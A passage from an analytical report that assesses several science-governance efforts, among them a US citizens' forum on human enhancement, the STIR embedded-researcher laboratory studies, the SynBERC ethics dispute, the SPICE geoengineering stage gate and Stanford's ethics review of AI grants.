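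Participants completed a questionnaire before the first meeting and again after the last. The table shows some of the results from Hamlett and colleagues and from Cobb's *Creating informed public opinion* (2011).

| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion on how risks compare with benefits | 55% | 3% |
| Benefits of enhancement exceed risks | 23% | 46% |
| Risks of enhancement exceed benefits | 6% | 28% |
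| Worried about the technologies | 65% | 80% |
| Hopeful about the technologies | 98% | 98% |
| Opposed to implants that send information from one brain to another | 30% | 51% |
| Opposed to bionic eyes with extreme zoom | 14% | 36% |
| In favour of implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% |
| Individuals, not insurers, should pay for most enhancements | 14% | 32% |

Participants learned something, and their average score on six factual questions rose from about 4 to 5.3. They also became more critical of particular devices, except the one with an obvious medical purpose. Whether they became more favourable to enhancement as a whole depends on which question is used. The share who thought the benefits exceeded the risks doubled, but mostly because people who previously had no opinion chose a side. On another question, the share who were at least somewhat certain that the benefits would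 be greater fell from 82% to 66%.

Critics of such forums argue that members of a small group drift towards the majority's initial view. Cobb tested for this on three questions by checking whether each panel's average moved further in its original direction and whether its members' views became more alike. He found no consistent pattern and concluded that social pressure did not explain the changes. This is reassuring but not decisive, because the comparisons involved only 6 to 14 people per site. Cobb suggests that the topic's unfamiliarity may have helped prevent these effects, and that a forum on a contentious topic such as stem cells might go differently.

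Other weaknesses affect the figures more. More than 350 people applied, the organisers chose 89, and 85 came to the first meeting, but Cobb could compare answers from at most 73. Panellists with missing final answers were disproportionately wealthy and highly educated. Their absence cannot explain a fall from 55% to 3%, but it may account for part of the smaller changes. Republicans made up 9% of the panellists but 27% of the country. The organisers also had no comparison group, such as similar people who only read the background document, so they could not tell whether a month of discussion added anything. Cobb says it is unclear whether a cheaper method would have worked as well.

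No one in government had agreed to respond to the recommendations. *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* reports that recruiters told applicants the forum would produce advice for policy makers, but it had no formal or direct link to their decisions. The organisers promised only to distribute the reports as widely as they could. In March 2009 several of the scholars briefed the Congressional Nanotechnology Caucus, a group of interested members of Congress. These accounts contain no sign that the briefing changed a law, a budget or a rule.

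The participants seem to have sensed this. After the forum they felt better able to take part in politics, but slightly less confident that officials would listen to people like them. Both changes were statistically significant. Cobb thinks the missing link to policy probably explains the loss of confidence, and warns that later forums could do harm if people leave feeling more competent and are then ignored. On the ladder set out earlier, the forum gives good evidence of a change in talk, but it doesn't reach the second step, a changed decision.

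### What the centre produced

Most of the evidence about the centre as a whole comes from its own reports to its funder. In its first four years, CNS-ASU reported 29 journal articles and 17 book chapters, all peer-reviewed, and more than 188 citations. Its students received 10 doctorates, 11 master's degrees and 23 bachelor's degrees. Staff created 13 courses and gave 265 seminars and similar talks. Related projects brought in about $2.5 million in further grants.

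These figures are respectable for an academic centre, but they measure activity, and an article on anticipatory governance can attract many citations without any engineer or regulator acting on it. The changes in scientific training are more interesting because they affected people outside the social sciences. A new doctoral programme in biological design at Arizona State required its students to have training in the social aspects of their work. About 1,000 users of a national network of nanotechnology facilities watched a training video that the centre helped make. NISE Net, a network of museums and other institutions that teach the public about science, built the centre's ideas into many of its educational products.

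The centre also reported that working with social scientists had "at least modest effect" on the knowledge, identity and practice of researchers, including laboratory directors as well as students. It said the collaborations had not slowed the technical work, and that early signs suggested they had sometimes improved it by contributing useful ideas. If this is right, the centre reached the second step in at least a few laboratories. However, the centre itself arranged the collaborations, judged their effects and reported them to the agency that would decide whether to renew its grant.

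Evidence that the centre influenced law is weaker. It gave survey data to federal nanotechnology officials and presented its ideas at a national science policy meeting in 2009. Officials could learn from the research in both cases, but neither is evidence that anyone made a different decision. The foundation renewed the centre's grant, which suggests that it was satisfied. However, it had asked for research, education and outreach, and a centre could do all of these well without changing nanotechnology.

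### Too little, too late?

The title of Bennett and Sarewitz's paper suggests that American research on nanotechnology's social effects was too small and came too late to matter. They wrote it in January 2005, before the centre existed, so it could not have assessed the centre's work. Their main complaint was that their own profession, scholars who study science and society, had paid almost no attention to nanotechnology until federal money for the subject appeared in about 2001.

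Bennett and Sarewitz count at least 37 works of science fiction about nanotechnology published between 1985 and 2000, many of which explored its social consequences. Journal databases show that scholars in the social sciences and humanities took little interest in it over the same period. Sarewitz's own 1996 book is among those they list as not mentioning nanotechnology. Engineers, activists and novelists had therefore framed the public debate by the time scholars joined it.

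The charge of "too little" was fair when they made it. In the first four years of the federal nanotechnology programme, the NSF had spent about $10 million on social research, while the federal government had spent about $2.7 billion on nanotechnology. That is less than 0.4%, compared with 5% for the equivalent work in the Human Genome Project and the 1% that a Dutch study had recommended for technology subsidies. Arizona's $1.2 million a year did not change the proportion much, since federal nanotechnology spending had reached $960 million in 2004.

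"Too late" is harder to judge, because it depends on the decision. By 2003 scientists were publishing about 23,000 papers a year with "nano" in the title. Nobody at the centre could undo the decision to launch a national programme, or the promises that had helped to sell it. But many narrower choices were still open. Van Merkerk found that lab-on-a-chip technology could still develop in many directions after more than 15 years, and most of the implants that the citizens' forum discussed did not yet exist. Bennett and Sarewitz were undecided. They even wondered whether the scholars' absence had helped, since it left congressional staff free to demand that social and technical research be integrated, which might have threatened the independence of both groups of researchers.

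The centre's nearest thing to an answer is a chapter written in 2010 by Roco, Harthorn and colleagues, *Innovative and Responsible Governance of Nanotechnology for Societal Development*. Guston was one of the four main authors, Mihail Roco had led the federal nanotechnology programme, and Barbara Harthorn directed the Santa Barbara centre. Citing Bennett and Sarewitz, they accept that scholars paid very little attention to nanotechnology's social dimensions in 2000, but argue that the field then made significant progress in a short time. Nearly half of all articles on these social dimensions had at least one author at an American institution, compared with about a quarter of nanotechnology articles in general. The field now had specialist journals, a scholarly society and an international community of researchers. They thought the United States was approaching a better balance between science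 and ethics.

This answers the complaint that scholars were absent, but it is much weaker evidence that their arrival changed the technology. Roco and colleagues report that innovation was moving ahead of regulation, partly because regulators were waiting for agreed standards, and that voluntary schemes for companies to report on their materials had had limited impact. They were also assessing a programme they had helped to run. The original critics, Bennett and Sarewitz, were not independent either, since both went on to work at the Arizona centre. The dispute therefore took place largely among colleagues, and an outside evaluator would have been better placed to settle it.

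## Social scientists placed in thirty laboratories

The Arizona centre was also the base for the largest test of integration, the Socio-Technical Integration Research project (STIR). Erik Fisher led it with Guston as co-investigator, and the NSF funded it. The project placed social scientists and humanists in 30 laboratories in 13 countries and recorded whether the laboratory scientists' thinking and practice changed. STIR's figures on laboratory practice are worth examining closely because the Dutch workshops and the citizens' forum had changed few decisions.

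### Midstream modulation

Science policy scholars often describe innovation as a stream. Funders make their choices upstream, and regulators deal with the results downstream. In the midstream, scientists pick materials, repeat or abandon experiments, and decide what to report. Midstream modulation means small changes to research at this point. Yaddanapudi, Fisher and Hahn (2026), in *Enhancing translation capacities of COVID-19 researchers through interdisciplinary collaboration*, define three stages:

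- In de facto modulation, values, assumptions and circumstances already steer the research, but the scientist doesn't notice.
- In reflexive modulation, the scientist becomes aware of these influences.
- In deliberate modulation, the scientist acts on this awareness and changes something in practice.

Yaddanapudi and colleagues follow one scientist on a German COVID-19 project through all three stages of modulation. In the first week, the scientist assumed that talking to the public would mean less time in the laboratory. A week later, while discussing a research decision, the scientist said that people need to trust a result and that conversations with the public help build that trust. By week 12, encouraged by the public's response, the scientist had decided to present results at the institute's open day. Yaddanapudi and colleagues class this as deliberate modulation, but their own definition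 requires a tangible change, and the scientist had only formed an intention.

Fisher developed the approach during a 33-month study of an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. Stavrianakis, an anthropologist who took part in STIR, describes its origins in *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)* (2015). Fisher wanted to know how laboratories could meet the 2003 nanotechnology act's demand for attention to social concerns. He did not object in principle to outside controls, but he thought they had been ineffective. Scientists have much freedom in their own laboratories, so he asked what would lead them to use it differently.

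### The decision protocol

Fisher's main tool is the decision protocol, a sheet of paper divided into four boxes. An embedded researcher and a scientist fill it in together for a decision the scientist currently faces.

- **Opportunity:** What do you have to decide? This can be any situation in which the scientist must commit to a course of action.
- **Considerations:** What bears on the decision? Answers might include cost, time, safety, a supervisor's expectations, or the people whom the work could affect.
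- **Alternatives:** What else could you do?
- **Outcomes:** Which alternative are you likely to choose, and what might follow from it?

The pair can return to any box as the conversation develops. The embedded researcher asks questions but is not supposed to recommend an answer or introduce their own values. At the end of the session, the scientist checks the embedded researcher's notes and interpretation. The pair repeats the exercise regularly to see whether the considerations and alternatives change.

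The opening questions can be ordinary. In *What happens in the Lab*, Schuurbiers (2011) describes asking molecular biologists whether they would repeat a gel run, a routine test that separates molecules by size. The answer could bring up money and time, but also a supervisor's expectations or how much checking a result needed before other scientists should rely on it. A question about a confidentiality agreement could lead to a discussion of private investors' influence on research.

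Stavrianakis describes one session in full. In a Basel laboratory he worked with Giovanni, a postdoctoral researcher who was improving a process for making the precursor of an antibiotic. Under "opportunity", Stavrianakis wrote down the question of how to bring the drug to market, and to which market. Under "considerations", Giovanni said that few drug companies were investing in antibiotics, though they would once resistance became serious enough. Under "alternatives", Stavrianakis asked what Giovanni could do in the meantime. Giovanni replied that the laboratory could produce enough for clinical trials and look for a pharmaceutical partner. It could also involve cosmetics companies, because the drug worked against acne. The likely outcome was a partnership with whichever industry would invest. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave Giovanni a copy, hoping that it would provoke further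 thought. About a week later, Giovanni said that a large pharmaceutical company had recruited him.

The session did raise a question about values. The head of the laboratory had said that antibiotics motivated his students because the work could save lives, yet Giovanni saw no conflict in switching to acne treatment. But Giovanni already understood his options and the limits on them, so he learned little from the protocol. The protocol also gave Stavrianakis no role in arguing that one option was worse than another.

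In Fisher's standard training example, an engineer at Colorado called an experimental material "messy", and Fisher asked what was wrong with it and what might replace it. After several weeks of such talks, the engineer switched to a material that was better for both the experiment and the environment, although the laboratory director's original design had specified the first one. The new material also opened a line of research for the whole laboratory. The laboratory could make this change itself, whereas Giovanni needed a company to invest.

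### What the thirty studies found

STIR was designed to test whether Fisher's results would hold in other laboratories and with much less time than 33 months. Ten doctoral students from nine universities were each to study two comparable laboratories, usually in different countries. Other researchers joined them, bringing the total to 30 studies. Each study was meant to last 12 weeks. The laboratories worked on nanotechnology, synthetic biology (the engineering of living cells), neuroscience and other new fields.

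Fisher writes in his final report to the NSF that 93% of the studies found that scientists had begun to see their work differently and to think in new ways about its place in society. He also reports that 83% found more deliberation about values and 66% found practical adjustments to procedures or research directions. These percentages correspond to 28, 25 and 20 of the 30 studies.

The embedded researchers were free to experiment with the protocol. Eleven used it often to structure their conversations, eleven used it seldom, and eight did not use it in this way. Fisher reports that practice changed in all of the first group, in 90% of the first two groups combined, and in none of the last. Since 90% of 22 studies must mean 20, practice changed in nine of the eleven studies in the middle group.

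| Use of the protocol | Studies | Practice changed | No change recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Seldom | 11 | 9 | 2 |
| Not at all | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 20 | 10 |

Embedded researchers recorded deliberation about the social side of the research in 21 of the 22 studies that used the protocol and in four of the eight that did not, for a total of 25. None of the researchers in those eight studies recorded a change in what the scientists did.

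Chance is very unlikely to explain this pattern. Eight studies picked at random from the 30 would all come from the ten without a change only about once in 130,000 tries. It is harder to work out what else distinguished the laboratories where the protocol was in regular use.

### What the scientists changed

The percentages count every adjustment equally, so their importance depends on what the adjustments were. *STIR*, an annual report to the NSF (Fisher and Guston, 2012), describes several. When Schuurbiers questioned a group's safety practices during a presentation, a heated debate followed, and several people began wearing their lab coats again. One had already been thinking about it but expected to "raise some eyebrows". The presentation seems to have given this person an excuse to do what they already thought was right.

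In a genetics laboratory, Shannon Conley, a political scientist, used the protocol with one researcher and led a group discussion of responsible innovation. During her study, the laboratory started a newsletter for patients. Paul Ellwood, a management researcher, worked with a scientist who was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates. After tests of the wet part of the washing cycle found nothing, the scientist tested the dry part, which revealed much more. The idea had come up in an earlier session with the protocol. Fisher's final report also describes one laboratory that shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours and another that found a new approach to a failed experiment.

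These changes differ a good deal in their value to society. The newsletter reached people outside the laboratory. The detergent tests could help show whether people swallow nanoparticles from their plates, though Fisher and Guston do not report what the developers did with the results. Saving 15 hours is a gain in efficiency, which may only mean that the laboratory produces the same technology sooner. Fisher sees such gains as evidence that creativity and social responsiveness can reinforce each other. The gains also helped him show sceptical scientists that an embedded researcher need not slow them down. But an assessment of whether STIR made research more responsible should count efficiency gains separately.

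In one case, Bastien Miorin, a master's student, discussed waste disposal with a researcher in an environmental engineering laboratory. The researcher then stopped putting nanomaterials in the municipal waste and called a meeting to decide whether to treat them as hazardous, but the group could not agree. Miorin and the researcher later argued that such discussions are still useful because they reveal gaps in policy that only people working in the laboratory would notice.

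The two annual reports give these events in different orders. In *STIR* (Fisher and Guston 2011), the researcher changes the disposal practice, the meeting ends without a clear answer, and he says that the dialogue may have been a "waste of time". In the 2012 version, he dismisses the dialogue first and changes his practice soon afterwards. The new order turns a man disappointed by the results into a sceptic who changed his mind. The discrepancy matters because, in midstream modulation, awareness is supposed to come before action.

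Most of the evidence about talk is also anecdotal. The director of Conley's first laboratory, for example, told her, "We don't really make decisions around here." At the end of a session with the protocol, one of the scientists there said, "I guess this really is a decision!" Fisher and Guston say that scientists denied making decisions at the start of most studies, and that this denial usually faded over several weeks. That change is useful in itself, because people who believe they make no decisions have no reason to consider different ones.

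A year and a half after Schuurbiers left his second laboratory, its director said that some of the new practices had "stuck" and others had not. The director thought the practices lasted only where they related to what the student already wanted from the research.

### Other explanations

Fisher describes the changes as correlated with the interactions, which is fair because nobody assigned the protocol at random. An embedded researcher with friendly hosts and plenty of current decisions to discuss could use the protocol every week, whereas one with suspicious hosts might have given up on it. Friendly hosts would probably also be more willing to change something. In addition, regular sessions produce more hours of contact and more notes in which to find a change.

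The embedded researchers also recorded the outcomes themselves, and they knew what the project hoped to find. At a workshop in 2010, Schuurbiers presented two examples of scientists reflecting on the values behind their work. One had decided to use a mouse gene instead of a human one because the human gene's origin was "a bit ethical". According to Stavrianakis, Fisher asked whether the thought had lasted or changed anything, and told the group, "If there are consequences, I care". He was right to press the point, and doing so suggests that he did not accept every example he was given. But the people collecting the data also learned from his questions which results would impress him.

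All the laboratories had agreed to take part, and their directors let an outsider attend meetings and question students for weeks. They were probably more open than average, so the results may not apply to laboratories that would have refused.

Schuurbiers's own studies, at Delft University of Technology and Arizona State, included a small comparison group. He followed four doctoral students for 12 weeks, spending 8 to 12 hours a week in the laboratory, and interviewed four others only at the beginning and end. He concluded that the method encouraged learning on two levels, much as Schot's criteria require: scientists found better ways to reach their existing goals and also questioned the goals themselves. The comparison makes it easier to separate the effect of his conversations with the students from what they would have learned anyway. But the four comparison students worked in the same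 research groups as the others, and Schuurbiers conducted the final interviews himself.

A stronger trial would randomly assign willing laboratories either to use the protocol or to have equally long conversations without it. People who did not know which laboratories had used the protocol could then judge the records of decisions. Thirty laboratories would be enough to detect a difference close in size to the one Fisher reported.

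Even so, STIR has better evidence of a changed decision, the second step on the ladder, than the Dutch workshops or the citizens' forum. Its records describe specific choices by individual people, and in cases such as the detergent tests they connect the choice to an earlier conversation. But they mostly don't give good reason to think that the scientist would not have done the same thing anyway. Scientists whose experiments keep finding nothing tend to try something else, even without such a conversation.

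### Industry and later studies

University scientists can often change direction without asking a customer or a marketing department. Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer (2012) noted that researchers had shown midstream modulation could enhance critical reflection in academic settings, but that few had examined whether it suited industry. They studied that question in industrial biotechnology. Flipse had already conducted a laboratory study in association with STIR, so he was extending the network's work from within, not independently checking Fisher's results.

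The same is true of the COVID-19 study, since Fisher co-wrote it with two others, but its format was lighter. Yaddanapudi and colleagues recruited five early-career researchers from a large German project, visited each workplace once, and then held most of the weekly sessions online. Twelve weeks was already much shorter than Fisher's 33 months, and this version also eliminated most of the time in the laboratory. For the online participants, the embedded researcher could observe little beyond expressions, tone of voice and body language during the calls.

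One participant left after five weeks for lack of time. Of the four who remained, one looked for ways to make a product cheaper so that more people could use it, and another began to redistribute project money within a research group. Both actions went further than the plan to attend an open day. All four said they were willing to take part in science communication.

The study had no comparison group. Yaddanapudi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot neatly separate the effect of the sessions from participants' ordinary professional development, and that an embedded researcher may steer the questions towards topics where reflection seems likely. They also warn against reducing the method to a box-ticking exercise, so the time it takes remains an obstacle. Others have since used the protocol in fields far from nanotechnology, including artificial intelligence.

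### A critic inside the project

Stavrianakis agrees that the protocol helps scientists describe how they make decisions. He says he turned on his recorder and took out a blank sheet more than a hundred times in Basel. But he complains that the exchange was one-sided. He had hoped that an anthropologist and a biologist would together identify a problem that neither could have identified alone. Instead, he reflected the scientists' own thoughts back to them, and his own ideas had no place in the conversation.

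Stavrianakis traces this to the way Fisher justified the work. An embedded researcher had to earn a place in the laboratory by helping it to function better on its own terms. The scientists could therefore take what was useful to them without questioning the purpose of their research. A scientist named Sven told Stavrianakis that he did not need any justification for his work. Others in the group said that ethical problems arose with stem cells, whereas they worked only with bacteria and cell-free systems. Fisher seems to have shared some of the unease, as he wondered aloud whether the project was "simply doing the modern project better".

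Part of this objection concerns what anthropologists should get out of collaboration, and a funder who only wants safer laboratories could reasonably ignore it. The rest concerns the results. If, as the laboratory director told Schuurbiers, a change survives only where it serves a student's existing research aims, the method will work best on decisions where the public interest and the laboratory's interest already coincide. The protocol also depends on what the two people using it know. A biologist and an anthropologist may both miss a hazard that a toxicologist or a factory worker would spot at once, and the four boxes cannot supply that knowledge.

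### The breakdown at SynBERC

Another group of anthropologists tried to avoid merely reflecting scientists' work back to them. Paul Rabinow, an anthropologist at the University of California, Berkeley, led the "ethics" component of the Synthetic Biology Engineering Research Center (SynBERC) and worked on it with Gaymon Bennett. SynBERC was a coalition of laboratories, led by Berkeley, that aimed to make living things easier to engineer. Rabinow and Bennett recall that before the NSF approved the money, it told the future director, the chemist Jay Keasling, that the award depended on including an ethics component. Keasling and his colleagues agreed.

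Rabinow and Bennett wanted to do more than the Human Genome Project's ethics programme, which had studied the consequences of other people's discoveries. In *From Bio-Ethics to Human Practice*, they argue that ethicists, anthropologists and biologists share a set of problems, and that collaboration takes "more than observation and advice". Their group says on its OpenWetWare page, *Rabinow lab*, that the disciplines should produce the work together from the outset. This was more ambitious than STIR, where the embedded researcher asked about a decision the scientist had chosen.

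The collaboration failed, and the participants disagreed sharply about why. GMWatch's *Lab fight raises U.S. security issues* (2011) reprints a *New York Times* report by Jennifer Gollan that gives both sides. In March 2010 the NSF found that parts of the work on security and risk appeared "primarily observational in nature rather than proactive and developmental", which was close to the opposite of what Rabinow and Bennett had set out to do, and called for a change of leadership. Six months later Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer and SynBERC's strategic director, replaced Rabinow. Rabinow stayed on as a researcher until he resigned in July 2011, and three of his doctoral students also left their posts.

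| Who | What they blamed |
|---|---|
| Rabinow | The scientists were indifferent to their responsibilities to society and largely ignored his practical proposals on security and preparedness |
| Keasling | Rabinow neither communicated what he wanted to do nor carried it out |
| Kevin Costa, the centre's administrative director | Nobody led the work: the scientists waited for Rabinow, and he waited for them to show more enthusiasm |
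| The NSF | The work on security was too passive, and progress required a new leader |

They also disagreed about the danger. Rabinow feared that someone could order harmless-looking DNA sequences and assemble them into a deadly virus. Keasling called the idea of a terrorist doing this through a commercial supplier "kind of far-fetched" and said that synthetic biologists policed themselves diligently. Costa complained that Rabinow had never written a handbook that scientists or companies could use, and that firms had asked for advice on what to tell the public in a disaster without getting it. Rabinow answered that his work was not hard to understand and that a public communication plan was not his responsibility.

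Rabinow and Bennett gave their own account in *Designing Human Practices*. According to Sharp's (2012) review, *Synthetic Collaborations and Experimental Human Science*, they describe the scientists as dismissive, uninterested and sometimes openly hostile. Sharp finds Rabinow's removal largely unexplained. In another review, Bundschuh notes that the scientists assumed the social scientists would learn their science but made no similar effort in return. Rabinow and Bennett conclude that where power is so unequal, collaboration will almost certainly fail without fundamental changes.

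Costa's explanation is perhaps the most useful because it can be true alongside the others. He and Rabinow agree that the centre did not put the security proposals into practice, but they disagree about whether it lacked a leader to do so or ignored them. Deciding between these accounts would require Rabinow's memoranda and the replies. Either way, nobody seems to have settled at the start whether Rabinow was there to investigate the centre, advise it or write its safety procedures. The NSF criticised from outside the quarrel between Rabinow and Keasling, but it had a stake too, since it had insisted on the ethics component.

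Stavrianakis was one of Rabinow's students at SynBERC and resigned with him, so he came to his verdict on STIR after a much worse experience. At SynBERC the anthropologists had raised their own concerns, including one about a serious hazard, and lost their positions. In STIR the embedded researchers let the scientists choose the topics and make the final decision, and most of their hosts ended up pleased with them. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from method, since the people, the subject and the size of the institution also differed. But the contrast suggests that STIR's good relations depended partly on the researchers not pressing an unwelcome point.

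Money and a formal mandate did not solve the problem. SynBERC had about $23.3 million from the NSF and paid Rabinow about $723,000 over five years, far more than a doctoral student would cost. He also reported directly to the centre's top administrators. The NSF required SynBERC to fill the post, but there is no sign that it required the scientists to respond to his recommendations.

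## Reviews that hold up research money: the SPICE balloon test and Stanford's AI grants

A funder can require more than the NSF did at SynBERC by withholding money until a team has dealt with social concerns. This gives assessors leverage that soft interventions such as the Dutch workshops lacked. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) did this with a geoengineering experiment in 2011, and Stanford University has done it with AI research grants since 2020.

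### A balloon, a hose and some water

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale, usually to counteract global warming. The SPICE project (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) brought together several British universities and the company Marshall Aerospace to study one method, in which particles sprayed into the stratosphere would reflect some sunlight before it reached the ground. Cressey, in *Canceled*, compares this effect to that of a large volcanic eruption.

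The engineers had in mind a 20-kilometre pipe held up by a balloon. Most of their work took place in laboratories and on computers, but they also wanted to try a small version outdoors, with the balloon one kilometre up. According to The Engineer's *Cancellation for field study in climate-change project*, they planned to study the effects of wind on the balloon while pumping 100 kilograms of water an hour. Parkhill and Pidgeon, who reported on public discussions of the project, explain that the trial would show how well computer models predicted the movement of the pipe and balloon, and would not test cooling.

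Pumping water up to a balloon is not very dangerous, and critics objected mainly to what the trial might lead to. ETC Group, a Canadian environmental organisation, called the trial "the Trojan Hose". Scientific American's *U.K. Geoengineering Tests Delayed until Spring* reported that the group also thought it would send the wrong signal to countries that had adopted a moratorium on geoengineering at a United Nations convention the year before.

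### The stage gate

EPSRC kept back the money for the outdoor trial, partly because peer reviewers had recommended it. The team had to pass a stage gate, a review that a project must satisfy before it receives money or permission to continue. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, describe five criteria:

- The team had identified the main risks of the trial and was managing them acceptably.
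- The trial complied with the relevant regulations.
- The team would explain the nature and purpose of the project clearly to everyone concerned.
- The team had described possible future uses and effects of the technology, and had a way to review them as new information arrived.
- The team had found ways to learn what the public and other interested parties thought of those uses and effects.

An ordinary safety review would cover risk and regulation. The other criteria were unusual because they made funding depend partly on a technology that did not exist yet and that the trial would not create.

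An independent panel chaired by the social scientist Phil Macnaghten met in mid-June 2011. It was satisfied on safety and regulation but wanted more work on communication, future uses and public views. Matthew Watson, the Bristol scientist who led SPICE, wrote on his blog that the panel allowed preparations to continue while the team engaged a broader range of interested groups (Watson, 2011). Researchers at Cardiff had already consulted members of the public about the test, according to the University of Cambridge's *SPICE Project announced at British Science Festival*.

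The team announced the trial that September, before it had passed the gate. EPSRC postponed it soon afterwards. The delay was likely to last until spring because winter weather would make flying difficult. The team cancelled the trial in May 2012.

Macnaghten and Richard Owen reviewed the process in *Nature* in November 2011. They thought the framework should have existed before the project did, support for the social research should have come earlier, and nobody should have announced a test date until the team had met the criteria. Watson broadly agreed, but he defended the announcement as an attempt at openness and said the team had needed clearer signals that a gate was likely. He supported the process even though it was holding up his own experiment, and on his blog he compared governance to a safety barrier at the edge of a cliff. But he was frustrated that other scientists had already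 carried out field trials with no governance, a problem that a British funder's stage gate could not solve.

### What stopped the test

Three explanations for the cancellation were in circulation, and they are easy to run together.

Public protest is the weakest explanation for the postponement. Sixty organisations signed a petition, promoted by ETC Group, calling on the British energy secretary to cancel the tests. Scientific American noted that the postponement came after the petition. Watson insisted that the decision came before the campaigners' letter arrived, and he later linked to a report that the government had rejected a call for suspension. Protest cannot explain why there was a condition to meet, because the panel had asked for more engagement in June, before the team announced the trial. It may, however, have made EPSRC more cautious in September.

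The evidence is much stronger for the patent dispute as the immediate cause. Peter Davidson, a consultant, and Hugh Hunt, a Cambridge engineer on the project, had applied for a patent on some of the technology. Davidson had also been an adviser at the workshop that gave rise to SPICE. Watson called this a potentially significant conflict of interest, and *A charter for geoengineering*, a *Nature* article from May 2012, reports that he considered it a decisive factor. The Conversation reports that the funders knew of the potential conflict before they awarded the £1.6 million grant, but some team members learned the details only much later. It found no suggestion that the two men had acted improperly, and said they wanted to protect the idea rather than make money from it. The team was also worried that no international rules covered geoengineering research.

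Physics World gives more weight to the gate, reporting that the trial could not go ahead because EPSRC had not given its approval, and "It's their money". The team's statement that it had decided to call off the trial can also be true, because the team could stop seeking the approval it needed to spend the money. Its members also had another reason to stop, which was that they wanted the trial's data for their computer models. The data would be worth less the longer they waited, and a further postponement would have amounted to cancellation.

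The gate therefore helped mainly by delaying the test. Without it, the balloon would probably have flown in the autumn of 2011, before some of the team knew the details of the patent application. The delay gave them time to find out, but it also used up the months when the trial would have been most useful. The benefit was partly luck, because none of the gate's five criteria dealt with who owned the technology.

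SPICE is still the clearest example of a changed decision, the second step on the ladder set out earlier. There is a dated record of the postponement, and the team had already announced a date for the trial, so it very likely would have gone ahead otherwise. It is less clear whether society gained from the change. The trial posed little danger in itself, and engineers lost some data when it was cancelled. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre called SPICE a "vital first-step" in the research needed before anyone could consider full-scale geoengineering.

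### The framework drawn from SPICE

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten used the case to develop a general framework for what they call responsible innovation. It has four dimensions:

- **Anticipation** means asking what might happen if the research succeeds, including effects that nobody intends, without trying to predict which will occur.
- **Reflexivity** means that researchers and funders examine their own assumptions and commitments and the limits of what they know. This is broader than Schot's use of the word.
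- **Inclusion** means bringing the public and other interested groups into discussions of a technology's purposes as well as its risks.
- **Responsiveness** means being able to change the direction or pace of the research because of the answers.

Anticipation and inclusion resemble foresight and engagement in Guston's anticipatory governance. Responsiveness is the more useful addition because it concerns power as well as understanding. The American citizens' forum did well on anticipation and inclusion, but nobody had to respond to its recommendations. In SPICE, EPSRC could respond simply by withholding its money.

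The framework does not specify how much of each quality is enough. SPICE had a public consultation before the panel met. The panel still wanted more, but another panel might reasonably have let the test go ahead. Macnaghten and Owen acknowledged in *Nature* that many of the questions had few right or wrong answers. Macnaghten had also chaired the panel, so the framework's account of good practice is partly an account of his own work. EPSRC adopted a version of the framework in 2013 as guidance for the researchers it funds, under the headings anticipate, reflect, engage and act.

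### How Stanford reviews AI grants

Institutional review boards (IRBs) at American universities can stop research, but their job is to protect the people who take part in a study. Under federal rules, they should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained. A project that trains an AI system on existing data may therefore not need IRB review, even if the system could later harm millions of people.

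Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) covers some of this gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its first year. The organisers arranged with a large AI institute at the university that no grant money would reach researchers until they had completed the review. It works as follows:

1. Applicants attach a short statement to their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, then give principles for reducing those risks and explain how their own design follows them.
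2. The institute chooses the proposals it wants to fund on their ordinary merits and passes them to the panel.
3. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from roughly the same field and one from a different field. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5. The applicants see only the comments.
4. The panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest scores and decides which applicants must reply.
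5. The panel's chairs handle the exchange, by email or in a meeting, until the panel can make a recommendation. The institute then makes the final decision.

The organisers began requiring principles and design choices after some early applicants named risks only to argue that they were unlikely. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange takes one to two weeks, and applicants add their written replies and commitments to the original statement.

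Panellists reviewing a project on AI tutors for schools asked whether schools might use the tutors to replace teachers, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. In response, the researchers committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present, testing the system with diverse groups, and consulting experts in educational equity throughout.

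Researchers on a project to detect stress at work warned that employers and repressive governments might use the technology to spy on people, but said only that they would take privacy and users' control seriously. The panel asked which design features would address the risk. The researchers explained how they would protect their data, but not what might happen once a company sold the technology. They eventually promised to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. This promise would do little to restrain a future employer, but the panel accepted it as proportionate to the risk.

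### What the first year changed

The panel reviewed 41 proposals in the first year. It sent back all six proposals for large grants and ten of the 35 for small seed grants, three of them more than once. It eventually supported every proposal, though at least one panellist had wanted to veto several.

Bernstein and colleagues counted the issues in the 35 seed proposals. The panel's column covers only issues that the researchers had not explicitly identified.

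| Issue | In the researchers' statements | Added by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent and data security | 14 | 6 |
| Whether affected people have a say in design and use | 13 | 8 |
| Deliberate misuse | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to a population, such as job losses | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |
| Privacy in general | 4 | 1 |

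Panellists raised new concerns about 26 of the 35 projects, but the panel passed 18 of those 26 without asking for a reply. One of the 18 was a project to interpret satellite and similar images for environmental purposes. Its researchers argued that authoritarian states had better sources of data for surveillance. Panellists pointed out that this was an assumption and made suggestions, but the researchers could take the money without answering.

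The organisers surveyed the lead researchers on the seed grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who replied, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their research, though with so few answers the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. All were willing to go through the review again, although 37% of those who had not been asked to reply to the panel would repeat the review only if they had to.

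Interviews support a more cautious conclusion. Four of the 16 researchers interviewed could name a concrete change. One had thought of reorganising a project on sensors in buildings to make privacy its main research question. Another changed how the project engaged with local experts. Six expected the review to shape their work later, five said it had changed nothing, and one said the panel's advice had come too late because the project already had its data. That last case is a small example of the Collingridge dilemma, which the review process was designed to avoid.

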